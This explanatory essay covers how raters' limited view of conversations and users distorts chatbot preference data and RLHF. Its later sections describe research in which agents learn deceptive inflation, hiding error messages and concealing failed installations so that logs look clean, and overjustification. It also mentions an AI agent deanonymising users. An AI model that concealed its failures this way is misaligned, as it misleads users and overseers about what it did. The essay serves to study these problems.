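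Showing raters the whole document may not be enough if they still score it piece by piece. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites results from a translation competition in which the gap in average scores between human translations and one machine's was 11–22% when raters judged segments alone, 24% when they judged segments with the document available, and 39% when they judged the document as a whole.

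In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) mixed segments from different translation systems into single documents, so that style and vocabulary changed from one segment to the next. Across 18,420 expert annotations of translations from English into Korean, these documents received scores statistically equivalent to those of documents from a single system. The usual rating task didn't get raters to record the inconsistency, though they could see it. When they saw matched passages and had to say which was the work of one translator, they were right in 87.3% of trials.

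A developer could therefore show a rater all 38 turns and still get a rating of turn 38 alone, if the form asks only whether the answer is clear, accurate and friendly. Asking whether anything earlier in the conversation makes the answer unsuitable would probably help. Similarly, to make sure that workers read the previous comment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked whether it was more toxic than the one being rated, less toxic or equally toxic.

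### Turn by turn or all at once

Developers also have to decide whether raters should judge one answer or the whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the two with BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Facebook. In the turn-by-turn version, a worker chatted with the bot and, at each turn, chose between replies from two models. In the whole-conversation version, other workers read two finished conversations, one from each model, and said which speaker they would rather talk to. Each speaker had six turns.

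In one pair of models, only one had been trained in conversation, and the other often gave replies that made little sense. Workers who were chatting preferred the trained model's reply 82% of the time after the opening turn, while workers who read whole conversations preferred it 70% of the time. When asked which model sounded more human, the chatting workers chose the trained model 84% of the time and the readers chose it 54% of the time. Another pair, a large and a small model with the same training, differed only subtly. The whole-conversation method did slightly better there, with readers preferring the large model 56% of the time and chatting workers preferring it 52% of the time.

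The turn-by-turn judges were also the people having the conversation, so the study can't separate the effect of judging single turns from the effect of taking part. Someone who has just asked a question will notice a nonsensical reply more easily than someone who reads it later. Chatbot ratings have the same problem, because paid raters almost always read a conversation afterward instead of taking part in it.

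In a related test, workers rated every reply as they chatted with one model and then gave the conversation an overall score. Ratings of later replies predicted the overall score better than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests that people give more weight to what they read last.

An overall score would work badly for the walking holiday conversation, because 19 of the chatbot's 20 answers may be excellent advice about trains and boots. The ibuprofen answer comes near the end, at turn 38 of 40, so a rater who noticed the danger might give it extra weight, but one who didn't would remember a pleasant and helpful conversation. It would be safer to have raters judge that answer separately, with the earlier turns available.

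*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of ratings, had three to five annotators compare answers to the last message of a conversation, with the earlier turns as context. But a model had rewritten the chatbot's earlier answers, and the annotators saw only the new versions. If a user wrote "the second one sounds good" about a list in the original answer, the annotators may have been looking at a different list.

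*InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images, combines the two methods. Crowd workers rate individual turns on four aspects, then the whole conversation on five, before stating a preference. This structure raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points but made the form longer.

### When more context makes ratings worse

Besides saving money, excerpts avoid giving raters context they may ignore. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding discussion and found that they tended to ignore the context completely, so the researchers chose to show only the previous comment and the discussion's title. If a rater skips a long history, the developer pays for a longer task but still gets a rating based on the last exchange, and can't tell this from the data.

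Context can also mislead people who do read it. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) looked at tweets whose labels changed after workers saw the preceding ones, about 12% of the dataset. Sometimes the context was needed. In other cases the new label was wrong, possibly because the earlier tweets were toxic and the workers judged the later one toxic too. In 31% of the cases, context seemed unimportant. A rater who has just read 18 good answers might make the opposite mistake and trust the 19th too much.

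Longer items can leave raters unsure what they are judging. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), two annotators who rated chatbot replies for empathy agreed more on single exchanges (average kappa 0.76) than on conversations with several turns (0.64). The paper attributes the gap to the annotators' different ideas about which turn to judge. The annotators did not rate the same items with more and less context, so the longer conversations may simply have been harder to judge.

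How the screen presents the context also matters. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compared two annual translation competitions across eight language pairs. The first showed raters one segment at a time, and the next kept the whole document on the screen. Raters agreed more on document scores with the second display, but they took considerably longer. The two competitions also used different texts and raters, so the display may not account for all of the improvement in agreement.

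Language models also have trouble judging long texts. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that models marked fewer translation errors when they had to check more text at once, and ranked translation systems less accurately. Directing the model to one sentence at a time, with the rest of the text still visible, largely solved the problem. Human raters might benefit from a similar approach, such as a screen that highlights turn 38 and lets them search the earlier turns for words like "allergic" or "diagnosed".

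Two studies of sensitive conversations suggest that distant turns often make little difference to ratings. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scored each reply in mental health conversations with only the user message before it as context. The average of these scores closely tracked the model's scores for whole conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) labelled conversations with AI companions using windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns. Switching the labelling model changed the labels three to five times more than widening the window from 4 to 16 turns did.

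Both studies used software to judge the conversations, and many of their categories, such as whether a chatbot asks a probing question, are visible in a single exchange. Averages can also hide rare errors. If one answer in 50 depends on something said much earlier, judging it from an excerpt could reverse its rating but barely change the average. A short excerpt may therefore be good enough for most purposes, but the exceptions are likely to include conversations in which a user mentions a medical condition, allergy, legal deadline or other fact once and expects the chatbot to remember it.

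### Why agreement can fall as ratings improve

Developers often use agreement between raters to decide how much context raters need, as Siro and colleagues did. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films, so they couldn't check which labels were right. They acknowledge that workers who saw the user's first request often agreed, but may not always have agreed on the most accurate label.

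Agreement between raters can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. A developer collects 100 preference comparisons. In 90 of them, a short excerpt contains everything that matters. In the other 10, the deciding fact comes earlier, and the excerpt makes the worse answer look better. Suppose any two raters who see the excerpts agree 90% of the time on both kinds of comparison. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.80. On the 10 difficult comparisons, a majority of three raters will nearly always pick the worse answer.

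The developer then shows the full conversations to new raters. Nothing changes in the 90 easy comparisons. In the difficult ones, each rater has an even chance of noticing the early fact and choosing the better answer, so two raters now agree only half the time:

| | Excerpts | Full conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 90 easy comparisons | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement on the 10 difficult comparisons | 90% | 50% |
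| Overall kappa | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Difficult comparisons the majority gets right | Almost none | About 5 |

A developer who looked only at kappa would go back to using excerpts. The drop in agreement on usefulness in the film experiment, from 0.68 to 0.56, could have a similar cause. Some workers who saw the full dialogue may have noticed a repeated recommendation that a shorter excerpt would have hidden. Their labels would then be better than the ones everybody agreed on, but confusion would also lower kappa.

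Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all read only turns 33 to 38. Nine such raters will just produce a firmer majority for ibuprofen, because none of them has seen what the user said about their kidneys in turn 3. Quality control can make the problem worse. Yu, Blanco and Hong used software to estimate each worker's competence, then repeatedly discarded the lowest scorer's labels until agreement reached a set level. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but such software infers competence largely from how well a worker's labels match everyone else's. If one rater in ten scrolls up to turn 3 and prefers the answer that warns about the user's kidneys, the software will lower that rater's score.

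## Ratings made without knowing who the user is

A rater can read every turn of a conversation and still not know the fact that determines which answer is better, because people don't repeat their medical history in every new chat. Suppose the user with chronic kidney disease never mentions it while planning the walking holiday, but did mention it a month earlier when asking ChatGPT about a blood test. ChatGPT's memory feature may carry the diagnosis over to the new chat, but a rater who reads all 40 turns won't see it and has no reason to mark down the ibuprofen answer.

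In a context-blind rating, the rater knows nothing about the user beyond what the conversation contains. A context-aware rater also gets information about the user, such as a profile. The difference matters because most advice depends on unstated conditions. Skipping breakfast is harmless for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. Putting spare cash into shares may suit someone with savings, but not someone who will need the money for next month's rent.

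A rater who doesn't know who the user is has to imagine someone, probably a fairly healthy person with some savings. That is close enough for most users, but the mistakes don't average out over many ratings because they keep affecting the same people, those who are ill, in debt or on their own.

### Advice for 72 invented people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much a user's circumstances change the safety of an answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described details such as each client's age, income, debts, health and family. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn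 to.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It did this once without a profile and again with the profiles for that subject. The answers themselves didn't change. These are the average scores across the three models:

| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
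| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". Ratings for highly vulnerable users dropped by 1.8 to 2.2 points for every model and subject.

One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist, and eating less if the numbers don't change. This plan is sensible for many adults but could trigger a relapse in this teenager. The answer includes advice for people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

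The paper's other worked example is less convincing. A single father earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides, then paying off credit cards. Kempermann and colleagues call the first step financially damaging because the cards charge more interest than savings earn. But if the cards charge 20% and the account pays 4%, waiting a month costs him about $47. A better objection is that the answer is full of terms like "CD ladder", which could put off someone with little financial experience.

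#### When users describe themselves

Real users often supply some context, so the researchers ran a second study in which the questions included one, three or five facts from the client's profile. They chose the facts from two rankings. Ten professionals per subject ranked the facts by what they would need to know, and 100 regular chatbot users per subject ranked them by what they would be likely to mention.

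When the question included five facts about the user, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4. For Claude's financial advice, the gap between the context-blind and context-aware scores fell by about half, from 1.74 points to 0.89, though the paper describes the effect of disclosure as minimal. The remaining gap is still a problem for context-blind raters, who would see those five facts in the prompt but not the rest of the user's profile.

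It made no clear difference whether professionals or users had chosen the facts, because the two groups mostly chose the same ones. Their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts on health subjects and 3.75 on financial ones. For questions about debt, the professionals included the client's health and the users didn't. The professionals also disagreed among themselves. On substance use, their rankings scored only 0.15 on a measure of agreement where 1 means identical rankings.

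This test was probably generous to users, since people may type less than they say they would in a survey.

### Real users' health conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, tried the same approach on real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, after a script on each user's device had removed names and other personal details. The histories included 15,555 health conversations from 754 of the users.

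The LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used a lightly edited version of Kempermann and colleagues' instructions. It scored each of ChatGPT's replies with the last five exchanges as context, and the lowest score applied to the whole conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted a score of 3 or below as high-risk. When the judge had no user profile, 21% to 26% of the health conversations in each country were high-risk.

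For the context-aware scores, another model went through each user's earlier conversations and built a profile of lasting facts that bear on health, such as a chronic condition, a habit or a money problem. This worked only for users who had already revealed such facts, which left 5,657 conversations from 427 users. These conversations were riskier than average even without the profiles. Adding the profiles raised the high-risk share from 29.3% to 44.9%, with a rise of between 13 and 17 percentage points in each country.

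The paper's percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of conversations:

| | Low-risk with profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk without profile | 2,970 | 1,030 |
| High-risk without profile | 150 | 1,510 |

About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk, and this share was nearly the same in all four countries. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of those that had looked high-risk became low-risk, typically because the profile showed that the danger didn't apply to that user.

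Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Without profiles, 28% to 38% of these conversations were rated high-risk, depending on the country, and with profiles 55% to 68% were. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a user in India to do heavy compound exercises. The judge first scored the advice 6 because the only danger it identified was poor form. With the profile, which mentioned surgery on the small intestine, the judge lowered the score to 1 because of the risk of a hernia. These results suggest that raters need at least as much background about the user for exercise questions as for symptom questions, though a developer might reasonably send only the symptom questions to doctors and leave the exercise questions to ordinary raters.

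A developer with only context-blind ratings would also miss a difference between age groups. Those ratings varied little with age. But when profiles were included, conversations from users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those from users aged 18 to 25, after allowing for the topic and the original score. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to what older users had disclosed, such as more chronic conditions and medicines, rather than to ChatGPT treating them differently.

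### Would human raters react the same way?

Neither study checked its context-aware scores against those of doctors or financial advisers. Kempermann and colleagues' instructions also let the judge subtract a point if the user was highly vulnerable and add one if the user had strong resources. That rule alone could account for half of the two-point drop and all of the rise among the least vulnerable users.

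The scale for safeguards is also a problem, because an answer must address all of the user's constraints to get the top mark in the context-aware version. An answer written without the profile can hardly do that for someone with a dozen constraints, so its mark may fall as the profile gets longer, even if most of the profile is irrelevant to the question.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the one-point rule but used identical scales for likelihood of harm, severity of harm and safeguards in both versions. All three moved towards more risk when the judge was given the profile. Likelihood rose by 0.55 to 0.73 points and severity by 0.32 to 0.39, while safeguards fell by 0.39 to 0.49. Together these changes explain 87.5% of the variation in how the overall score changed, so the one-point rule can't be the main reason it changed. Chance is also a poor explanation, because random changes would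 have gone both ways about equally often, whereas 1,030 conversations became high-risk and only 150 became low-risk.

Their argument doesn't rule out priming. The same model gives all three scores after searching the user's illnesses, money troubles and family conflicts for anything that might add to the risk, and this could lower its scores whatever the question. A simple control, which neither study included, would be to give the model an equally troubled profile that has no bearing on the question, such as hearing loss for a question about vitamins. If the scores fell almost as far, the profile's relevance wouldn't be the reason.

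The human check in the second study is limited too. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had called high-risk without a profile, and found a concrete fault in each. That supports the scores given without a profile, but the check didn't cover the conversations in question here, which the judge called high-risk only when it had a profile.

#### People and language models given the same context

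In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues gave the same kind of context to human and LLM judges. They collected vague questions, such as whether coffee is good for you, and had language models write follow-up questions with plausible answers, for example about the user's blood pressure or preferred level of detail. The judges compared answers from pairs of chatbots, either with or without seeing these details. The chatbots had not seen the details, so their answers were the same in both cases.

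This table shows how many percentage points the first chatbot in each pair won by. A minus sign means it lost.

| Pair | People, no context | People, context | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | −9 | −10 | −14 | +8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | +21 | +9 | 0 | −10 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | −15 | −13 | +16 | −6 |

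Adding context changed which chatbot the LLM judges preferred in all three pairs, but it didn't change which one people preferred in any of them. In the second pair, Claude had led by 0.3 points with the LLM judges before context was added. People judged only 100 questions per pair, so each of their margins could easily be off by 10 points. Many of the details in the context concerned tastes, such as the length of a summary, rather than anything that could hurt the user.

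LLM judges may treat too many facts about a user as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators decided whether a given fact about a user mattered for a given prompt. The answer was yes about 20% of the time for the annotators and 40% to 60% of the time for LLM judges.

Human raters would surely object to a calorie plan if they knew it was for a teenager recovering from anorexia. They would probably give it a lower score, but perhaps by less than two points on average.

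#### Scores and preferences

When a model is trained on preference comparisons, a lower score matters only if it changes which answer the rater prefers. If a rater takes two points off both answers after seeing the user's profile, the preference stays the same. Kempermann and colleagues' average scores suggest this may happen often. GPT-5 scored highest, Gemini second and Claude third on both health and finance, and the order was the same without a profile and at every level of vulnerability.

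Seeing the user's profile could reverse many raters' preferences between two answers without those averages showing it. In the knee example, the kidney diagnosis lowers the score of the ibuprofen answer and raises that of its rival. The two-point drop in safety doesn't measure how often raters who don't see the profile choose the wrong answer. To measure that, researchers would need to have people compare rival answers with and without the profile and count how often their choice changed.

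### What outsiders miss

A rater may also misread what the user feels, which matters when the instructions ask for a suitable amount of warmth. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outsiders then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

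The outsiders' majority labels often disagreed with the writers' own. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The median across emotions was 0.28 for outsiders demographically similar to the writer and 0.24 for those who weren't, so similarity helped only a little. Majority labels from five language models agreed with the writers' labels slightly more than either group's did, with a median of 0.32.

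Some of this disagreement comes from the task, because joy and excitement are hard to tell apart and a few writers seem to have labelled their posts carelessly. But other posts gave outsiders few clues to what the writer felt. One writer introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism.

Outsiders can also struggle even when they know what the user wants. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human raters agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40% for prompts tailored to somebody else's preferences. The tailored set was small and the 40% is very uncertain. Still, raters said they had to track more requirements and judge for someone whose tastes they might not share.

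#### Do users want the chatbot to remember?

Users know their own circumstances best. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to real questions they had asked ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two answers to each question, one with nine stored facts about the person and one without. The researchers selected pairs in which the facts made a substantial difference.

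When the chatbot had instructions to use the facts where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 39% of the time and the one without it 42% of the time, and otherwise saw little difference. When the instructions encouraged it to use the facts as much as possible, people preferred the answer without memory 49% of the time and the one with it 35% of the time.

In the 291 comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge with access to the stored facts, chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, chose it 81% of the time. Always picking the answer without memory would have matched people's choices 55% of the time, and neither model did much better than that.

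A reward model that the researchers trained on such comparisons was right 73% of the time. That may be close to the highest accuracy possible, because people aren't perfectly consistent. When ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer as before in 68% of them.

These results are another reason not to assume that people react to personal context as LLM judges do. They don't show that context is unimportant for safety, because participants were told to leave sensitive information out of their profiles. People also don't always prefer the safer answer. Someone recovering from anorexia might well choose the calorie plan. Users can say whether a reminder of their job or children improved an answer, which is a reason to let them rate their own conversations, but a doctor may be a better judge of harm.

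### Showing raters a memory summary

One remedy is to give raters a summary of the information the chatbot has about the user, as OpenAI sometimes does in Project Lily. The summary helps raters catch mistakes like the ibuprofen answer. It also makes ratings fairer, because raters can see which facts the chatbot had. In both safety studies, the judge could mark an answer down because of facts the chatbot had never received, or may not have kept.

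The summary is also the most revealing text on the rater's screen. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) points out that a full chat history is long and mixes recipes, homework and half-finished questions, while the memory file is short and contains what the system selected to keep. The memory file therefore gives a quicker picture of a person's life.

The contractors in Cox's report don't see usernames, but a few ordinary facts can still identify a user. Suppose a contractor reads in a summary that the user lives in a town of 50,000 people, has kidney disease, teaches and has twins. If one resident in 25 has kidney disease, one in 100 teaches and one in 50 has twins, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of matches falls from 50,000 to 2,000, then 20, then 0.4, so the user is probably the only person who fits.

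In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access along with pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's AI-led interviews with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

A summary can also be wrong. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 36% to 54% of health conversations, depending on the country, weren't clearly about the user's own health. If software records a mother's diabetes as her son's, a rater will mark down good advice to the son. The researchers told their judge that the extracted facts might be contradictory or inaccurate, and human raters would need the same warning.

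Showing raters only the facts relevant to the question reduces the privacy risk, but, as with selective redaction, a person or software must decide which facts those are. The professionals' disagreements over substance use suggest that this won't always be easy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. This would limit what a company stores, but a rater who sees the profile can still remember it.

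Better-informed ratings also do less good if the reward model doesn't get the same information. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask how to lose weight, five are recovering from an eating disorder. Raters who see the users' profiles prefer a calorie plan to a more cautious answer for 80% of the other 95 people and for none of the five, so the plan wins 76% of the comparisons. A reward model trained without the profiles will score the plan higher for everyone, because the comparisons record which answer was better but not how much harm the worse one might do.

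Raters can reward some kinds of caution without personal information about the user. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 15 physicians saw only a patient's question and a chatbot's answer, and could mark the answer as missing something important. One such answer, about "period bleeding", assumed the patient was still menstruating and didn't ask about menopause. By the same standard, a physician could prefer a diet plan that opens with the warning about eating disorders, regardless of who asked for it.

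A developer could also pair each question with invented profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did. A rater could judge the knee advice for a healthy walker, for someone with kidney disease and for someone who takes blood thinners, without learning anything about the person who asked. The developer could train the reward model on the same profiles, but would still have to decide which kinds of people to invent, and would need figures from real users to know how common each kind is.

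## What a reward model learns from raters who see only part of the events

Even a rater who reads every turn and knows the user's circumstances may not see what the chatbot did. When a chatbot searches the web, runs code or installs software, the conversation may contain only its account of what it did. Researchers call it partial observability when a rater doesn't see everything that determines how good an outcome is. A missing turn, a masked diagnosis and an unread error log are all examples.

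*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of the events. In its main example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) installs programs on a user's computer, and the rater reads only a log. The agent can hide a command's error messages from the log by adding a few characters to the command. The log of a failed installation then looks the same as the log of an agent that never tried to install the program.

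### True and apparent returns

The return, written G, is the total value of everything that happened, by the rater's own standards. A rater who sees only part of the events has to form a belief about the rest, and values the view at the average return under that belief. This average is the apparent return:

G_obs(events) = sum, over every possible course of events, of (the rater's belief in it, given the view) × (its true return G)

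Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program. A success is worth 10, and a failure that the agent reports is worth 0. A failure that the agent conceals is worth −2, because the user will then rely on a broken program. The rater sees only the agent's closing message, which looks the same after a success as after a concealed failure. If the rater believes that 80% of these messages follow a success, each result appears to be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6.

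| What happened | What the rater sees | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Clean result | 10 | 7.6 |
| Reported failure | Error report | 0 | 0 |
| Concealed failure | Clean result | −2 | 7.6 |

The concealed failure is the worst outcome, but a rater doesn't have to be gullible to rank it above the honest report. Suppose a success is worth 10, an honest report 0 and a concealed failure −2, and let q be the share of clean results that the rater believes are successes. The rater prefers a clean result to an honest report whenever 10q − 2(1 − q) is above zero, which means whenever q is above one in six. Even a rater who thinks that four in five clean results are concealed failures would prefer a clean result.

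### Why training follows the apparent return

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to apparent returns:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k × (G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)))

Here k measures how consistently raters pick the option they value more. When k is 0.2, they prefer a concealed failure to an honest report 82% of the time. If they could see everything, they would prefer the concealed failure 40% of the time.

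Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the raters had seen everything, so the reward model learns to score the concealed failure itself as 7.6 points better than the honest report. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, training recovers G_obs exactly, apart from a constant added to every score. The constant doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, so the agent learns whatever behaviour has the highest average G_obs. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

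The rater's belief may have been accurate when the ratings began. Say the agent succeeds at 40 tasks in every 100 and at first conceals 10 of its 60 failures. Raters then see 50 clean results, 40 of which are successes, so 80% is exactly right. But training changes the agent's habits, and the reward model still reflects the old belief:

| What the agent does with its 60 failures | Average true return | Average apparent return |
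|---|---|---|
| Reports all of them | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Conceals 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Conceals all of them | 2.8 | 7.6 |

At the start the two averages agree, so a developer who checked the ratings then would find nothing wrong. Training on those ratings still pushes the agent towards the bottom row, which has the highest apparent return and the lowest true return.

Lang and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would value clean results at 10 if they came from the agent that reports every failure and at 2.8 if they came from the agent that conceals every failure, and would therefore rank the two agents correctly. No real rater has this knowledge, especially about a model that is still changing.

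#### More ratings of the same view

After 100 comparisons between a concealed failure and an honest report, the developer would estimate the raters' preference at 82%, give or take about 4 points. After 10,000, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be about 42 points above the 40% that fully informed raters would give.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) calculates how many comparisons a developer needs when feedback is biased in a small share of cases. More comparisons eventually help in that setting, but the calculation assumes that the two sets of values the developer is trying to tell apart would produce different ratings. If both sets led raters to make exactly the same choices, the developer couldn't tell them apart with any number of comparisons.

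Giving some raters a different view, such as the agent's full log, can help. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive ratings from such raters with many cheap ones. If the developer simply pools them, the honest report in the repair example would win a majority only if more than three-quarters of the comparisons came from raters with the full log. A developer that records what each rater could see can give the informed ratings priority, and would need far fewer of them.

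### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Partial observability can make a rater value events too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately, as the average overestimation (E⁺) and the average underestimation (E⁻) that an agent's behaviour produces. They are linked by a simple identity:

average apparent return = average true return + E⁺ − E⁻

This can lead to two faults, both defined by comparison with the best possible agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates its return more and its apparent return is higher. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates its return less but its true return is lower. In other words, it sacrifices true return to give the rater a more accurate picture.

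The main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same view. It concerns two agents, one that is best by apparent return but not by true return, and one that is best by true return but not by apparent return. Compared with the second agent, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof follows from the identity. The agent that RLHF favours has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the better agent, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

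An agent is "deceptive" here if its behaviour makes raters overestimate it more and training rewards this. It doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. An agent could meet the definition without representing the rater's beliefs at all, just because the runs without error messages got better scores.

In the repair example, the agent that conceals all 60 failures shows deceptive inflation. Overjustification appears if the agent can also prove a success by attaching a long test report, which takes up a point's worth of the user's time. The report lowers the true value of a success from 10 to 9 but raises its apparent value from 7.6 to 9. Training therefore favours the report, though the user would be better off without it. The agent with the highest apparent return would attach proof to every success and conceal every failure, showing both faults.

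Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week to talk to an adviser. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the full hour describing the work. A chatbot whose raters see only excerpts might similarly learn to restate the user's medical history in every answer, so that no rater could think it had forgotten.

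#### When no level of trust is right

Making raters more suspicious isn't enough, as another of the paper's examples shows. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for calculations. The attempt works half the time. With the normal settings, the log shows only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can instead choose a verbose log, which also shows successes but is tedious to read.

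The paper's rewards make a success worth 5 and a failure −1, and the verbose log takes 1 off a success. Counting from the point where Python is ready, that gives these averages for a trusting rater, who believes that 90% of silent logs mean success, and for a sceptical one, who believes that 10% do:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, trusting rater | Apparent return, sceptical rater |
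|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with the normal log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries, with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With the trusting rater, the agent learns to do nothing, because the rater gives a silent log most of the credit for a success. With the sceptical rater, it learns to produce the tedious log. The switch comes at a belief of 30%. The best choice, trying with the normal log, never scores highest at any level of trust, because doing nothing always produces a silent log that looks as good as one from a success, while trying can produce an error message.

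*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant can have three kinds of incentive to take actions that show the human less, even when it completely shares the human's goals, so withholding information isn't always a fault. But the paper proves that there is always a best overall strategy that doesn't interfere with what the human sees.

### Working backwards from the rater's belief

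If a developer knows what raters believe when they see a clean result, it can try to infer their real values from their choices. Let S be the true return of a success and C that of a concealed failure, with the honest report fixed at 0. Raters who believe that 80% of clean results are successes reveal only this:

0.8S + 0.2C = 7.6

The true values, 10 and −2, fit the equation, but so do 7 and 10, which would make concealing a failure better than succeeding. Lang and colleagues call what remains undecided the "ambiguity". They prove that changing the return by anything within the ambiguity would leave the raters' choices exactly the same, so no learning method could detect the change from the ratings alone.

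A second kind of view can remove the ambiguity. Suppose raters sometimes see a clean result from a less reliable version of the agent and believe that only half of such results are successes. They value these results at 4, which gives a second equation, 0.5S + 0.5C = 4. Only S = 10 and C = −2 satisfy both equations. The developer has recovered the raters' values even though no rater knew whether a particular result was a success.

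The ambiguity can also disappear because of how the stages of a task add up. In the NumPy example, a silent log can result from either a quiet success or no attempt. Other logs determine the value of making no attempt, so a developer who knows the rater's belief can subtract that part to find the value of the quiet success.

In practice, the developer will know the belief only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small the error must be depends on the views. Suppose raters trust 80% of one kind of clean result and 78% of the other, but the developer thinks the second figure is 81%. The equations then give 2.8 for a success and 26.8 for a concealed failure. This error of three percentage points makes the worst outcome look like the best, because the developer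 is wrong about which view raters trust more.

#### The experiments

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on the NumPy example and on a similar one involving CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. In the CUDA example, a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. For each example, they trained one reward model the standard way and another with the rater's belief built in, then calculated the agent's best behaviour under each model.

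| Case | Standard RLHF | With the rater's belief built in |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time, rater suspects a hidden failure at 50% | Tries and hides errors | Tries and hides errors |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time, rater suspects a hidden failure at 90% | Tries openly | Doesn't try (best) |
| NumPy, trusting rater | Doesn't try | Tries, normal log (best) |
| NumPy, sceptical rater | Tries, verbose log | Tries, normal log (best) |

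In the first CUDA case, the agent gets more reward by hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance of hidden errors above five in six. In the second, the agent would do best to leave CUDA alone, since the attempt usually fails. But a rater who suspects a hidden failure 90% of the time penalises an agent that stops without trying, so standard RLHF teaches it to make the attempt and leave any errors visible.

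Building in the belief produced the best behaviour in three of the four cases, but only the two NumPy results clearly support the method. In both CUDA cases, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't determine separate values for the two kinds of success. Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in the second CUDA case to luck.

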